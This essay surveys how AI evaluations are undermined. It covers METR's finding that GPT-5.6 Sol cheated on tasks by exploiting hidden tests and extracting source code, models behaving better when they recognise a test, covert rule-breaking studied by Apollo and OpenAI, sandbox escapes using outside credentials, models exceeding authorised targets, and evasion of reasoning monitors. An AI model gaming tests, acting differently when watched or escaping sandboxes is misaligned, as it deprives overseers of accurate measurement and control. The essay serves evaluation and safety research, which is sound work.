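METR (2026) counts a run as cheating if the model improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

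| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of full-time work. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore looks like either an ordinary model of its generation or a huge advance, depending on the scoring rule.

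The highest estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is more than 20 times the lowest. Choices in the analysis affected earlier results much less. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a mistake in its curve fitting had lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent.

The example with two task lengths shows how cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose the model cheated in 10 of the 18 long runs that counted as failures. METR's usual rule counts cheating runs as failures, so the horizon stays at four hours. Discarding those runs leaves 2 successes in 10, and the horizon rises to 5.5 hours. Counting them as successes gives 12 in 20, so the model succeeds more than half the time on 16-hour tasks. The curve then reaches 50 percent beyond the longest task, at 30 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

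Discarding the runs in which the model cheated removes evidence about the tasks that matter most. If the model had cheated in every 16-hour run, only the one-hour tasks would remain, and we couldn't estimate how quickly the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. METR lost all its data on several informative long tasks in this way. The upper end of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

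### What knowing the mechanism could settle

The three estimates differ in what they assume the model would have done without cheating. In the example, let $q$ be the share of the ten cheating runs in which the model could have solved the task honestly. Its success rate on the long tasks would then be

$$\frac{2 + 10q}{20}.$$

The horizon is four hours if $q$ is 0, 8.7 hours if it is 0.5, and 30 hours if it is 1. Discarding the cheating runs gives the same horizon as setting $q$ to 0.2, the success rate in the honest runs. This would be right if the model cheated equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. Discarding makes the model look too capable if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. If it takes any shortcut it finds, METR's usual rule makes it look less capable than it is.

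Knowing the mechanism could help determine $q$. Researchers might find from the activations that the model had worked out a correct solution before it used an exploit. They might also suppress whatever leads it to the exploit and see whether it then solves the task, although this could damage other parts of the computation.

A simpler test is to repair the loophole and run the task again. When METR (2026) assembled Time Horizon 1.1, the set of tasks it used for GPT-5.6 Sol, it changed or removed some tasks that were easy to exploit. But a capable model may find another loophole, and a model that fails the repaired task might still have succeeded with a different prompt.

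Which scoring rule to adopt depends on why someone wants the measurement, so even a complete explanation of the model wouldn't determine it. A company that needs working software gains nothing from an answer copied from the test's source code. But an evaluator who worries about an agent escaping its restrictions should take the ability to find that code seriously, even though the task was meant to measure something else.

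Even a perfect understanding of GPT-5.6 Sol would not fix the shortage of long tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take people at least eight hours, up from 14 in the original set. Researchers with that understanding could predict whether the model would solve a 100-hour task, but someone would still have to write the task and establish that it takes a person 100 hours.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is poor evidence that a particular model follows it. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR reports that the review didn't change its conclusions.

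### Newer tests and real work

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes much longer tasks than those in the earlier set, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful. The longer tasks partly address the shortage. Open-ended tasks are harder to add in large numbers because people have to mark them.

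Tests with clear answers may also overstate how much models can do in ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of around 16 minutes, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. At Google, they succeeded at the same rate on tasks of around nine minutes. Naam calculates that estimates based on METR's tests are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

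These ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the benchmark figures from a general index of capability. The figures being compared also come from timing different people. Naam notes that a specialist may finish a task up to ten times faster than METR's contractors, which could explain much of the gap but not all of it.

A clear success is easier to interpret. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that this later model broke into a simulated company network in all 12 attempts. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage it. Even so, the institute says the results show only the model's minimum capabilities.

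### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It weakens the inference from test to use because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose that a model recognises a test in a share $a$ of runs, misbehaves at rate $r_1$ when it does and at rate $r_0$ when it doesn't. The tests then show a rate of

$$a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0,$$

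but the rate in real use will be $r_0$ if the model never suspects a test there. With $a = 0.9$, $r_1 = 7$ percent and $r_0 = 34$ percent, the tests would show 9.7 percent, less than a third of the true rate in use. Running more tests of the same kind would only measure the wrong number more precisely.

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI found that models can come to recognise tests more often during ordinary training. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), they studied a run of reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The run was meant to improve the capabilities of OpenAI's o3 and included no safety training. The researchers tested the alignment of versions of the model from different stages, meaning whether they behave as their developers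 intend. The share of cases in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being tested rose from 2 to 20.6 percent.

The study also found evidence that recognising a test affects the model's behaviour. The model took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when it treated the situation as a test in its reasoning. Training o3 against such actions reduced their rate from 13 to 0.4 percent, but part of that improvement may have come from better recognition of tests. The percentages for test recognition count only cases where the model put that recognition into words.

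The rates of 7 and 34 percent in the calculation come from a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran models in a test environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the sentence and 7 percent with it. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the figures were 57 and 53 percent.

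The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls the results very tentative. Telling a model that it is being tested is also different from the model working that out itself. But the large difference between the two models suggests that a lower cheating rate in tests may not carry over to real use. METR had already warned that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat.

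The same doubt applies to an encouraging result for GPT-5.6 Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in the public product, while GPT-6 Astra never did. GPT-6 Astra may have learned either to respect limits or to recognise this kind of test.

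Evaluators can look for signs of recognition in a model's written reasoning, but this evidence is becoming less dependable. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades monitoring of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra does in some tests.

### Looking for recognition in the activations

Developers have therefore begun to look for evaluation awareness inside their models. Anthropic did this for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and reported the results in the model's 2025 system card, a safety report. The researchers found activation directions that distinguished realistic scenarios from artificial ones, as well as sparse autoencoder (SAE) latents related to fake or suspicious content. They suppressed these during behavioural tests, and in some tests the model then misbehaved more often. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests contributed to the model's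 good behaviour but did not explain all of its improvement over earlier models.

This is stronger evidence than a probe could provide, but it doesn't show how the model would behave in a situation it believed to be real. The suppressed directions may carry other information, such as general suspicion of a harmful request, and the model may have recognised the test in ways the researchers did not suppress.

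The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 uses internal evidence more systematically. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for biology and cybersecurity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts how an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge then scored, from 1 to 10, how far the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. A score of 6 or more meant that internal readings linked this recognition to something specific the model did.

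Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Claude Opus 5. These scores can include recognition that the model never wrote down. cheema objects that the card has little or no information about whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use the 43 percent figure to adjust the other results.

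The missing estimate matters for one of the card's most favourable findings. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic put the model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from other systems. There were more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which could only be solved by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of them, compared with 21 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 39 percent for Mythos 5.

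Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 also said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the researchers repeated the sandbox scenarios while suppressing the internal signs that a model recognises a test, as they did in other tests of Sonnet 4.5, they could estimate how much of the improvement depends on that recognition.

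Evidence from activations is only one part of Anthropic's judgement of risk, which also draws on monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and outside testing, and events can outweigh all of this evidence. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised Anthropic's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to uncertainty following recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

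### Whether interpretability can provide assurance

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argues for relying on internal evidence. His goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most problems with a model by 2027. He compares this to a brain scan that could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power even if the model behaved well in every test. In his main example, one team at Anthropic deliberately gave a model a fault and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools.

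About ten days later, Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, disagreed in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). Nanda accepts that internal evidence is useful, but argues that current methods make too many errors and leave too much of a model unexplained to provide high confidence that it isn't deceptive. Nanda doesn't think tests of behaviour can provide this confidence either, and recommends combining several imperfect methods so that one may catch what another misses.

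Both positions support using interpretability alongside other tests, so they are closer on what to do now than their titles suggest. They differ on whether interpretability can become reliable enough to settle the matter when the other tests look good. The experiment with a planted fault only partly supports Amodei because the researchers knew there was something to find, as in the work on sleeper agents.

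Later replies have mostly concerned what interpretability researchers should aim for. Nanda's team went on to argue for judging the field by progress on practical problems. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the more ambitious goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that real understanding should still help when models fail in new ways, while a tool tuned to today's known problems may not. The evidence so far favours Nanda on reliability, since SAE latents and attribution graphs leave out much of the computation even in simple cases, but it doesn't show that Gao's goal is impossible.

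METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol found it somewhat reassuring that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour so obviously. OpenAI noticed and reported this behaviour, so it would probably have noticed worse tendencies too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might become more concerned, because training could have taught the model to avoid detection. METR considers it impossible to rule this out with an ordinary test before release, and thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems.

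METR later received unusually broad access to assess how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together.
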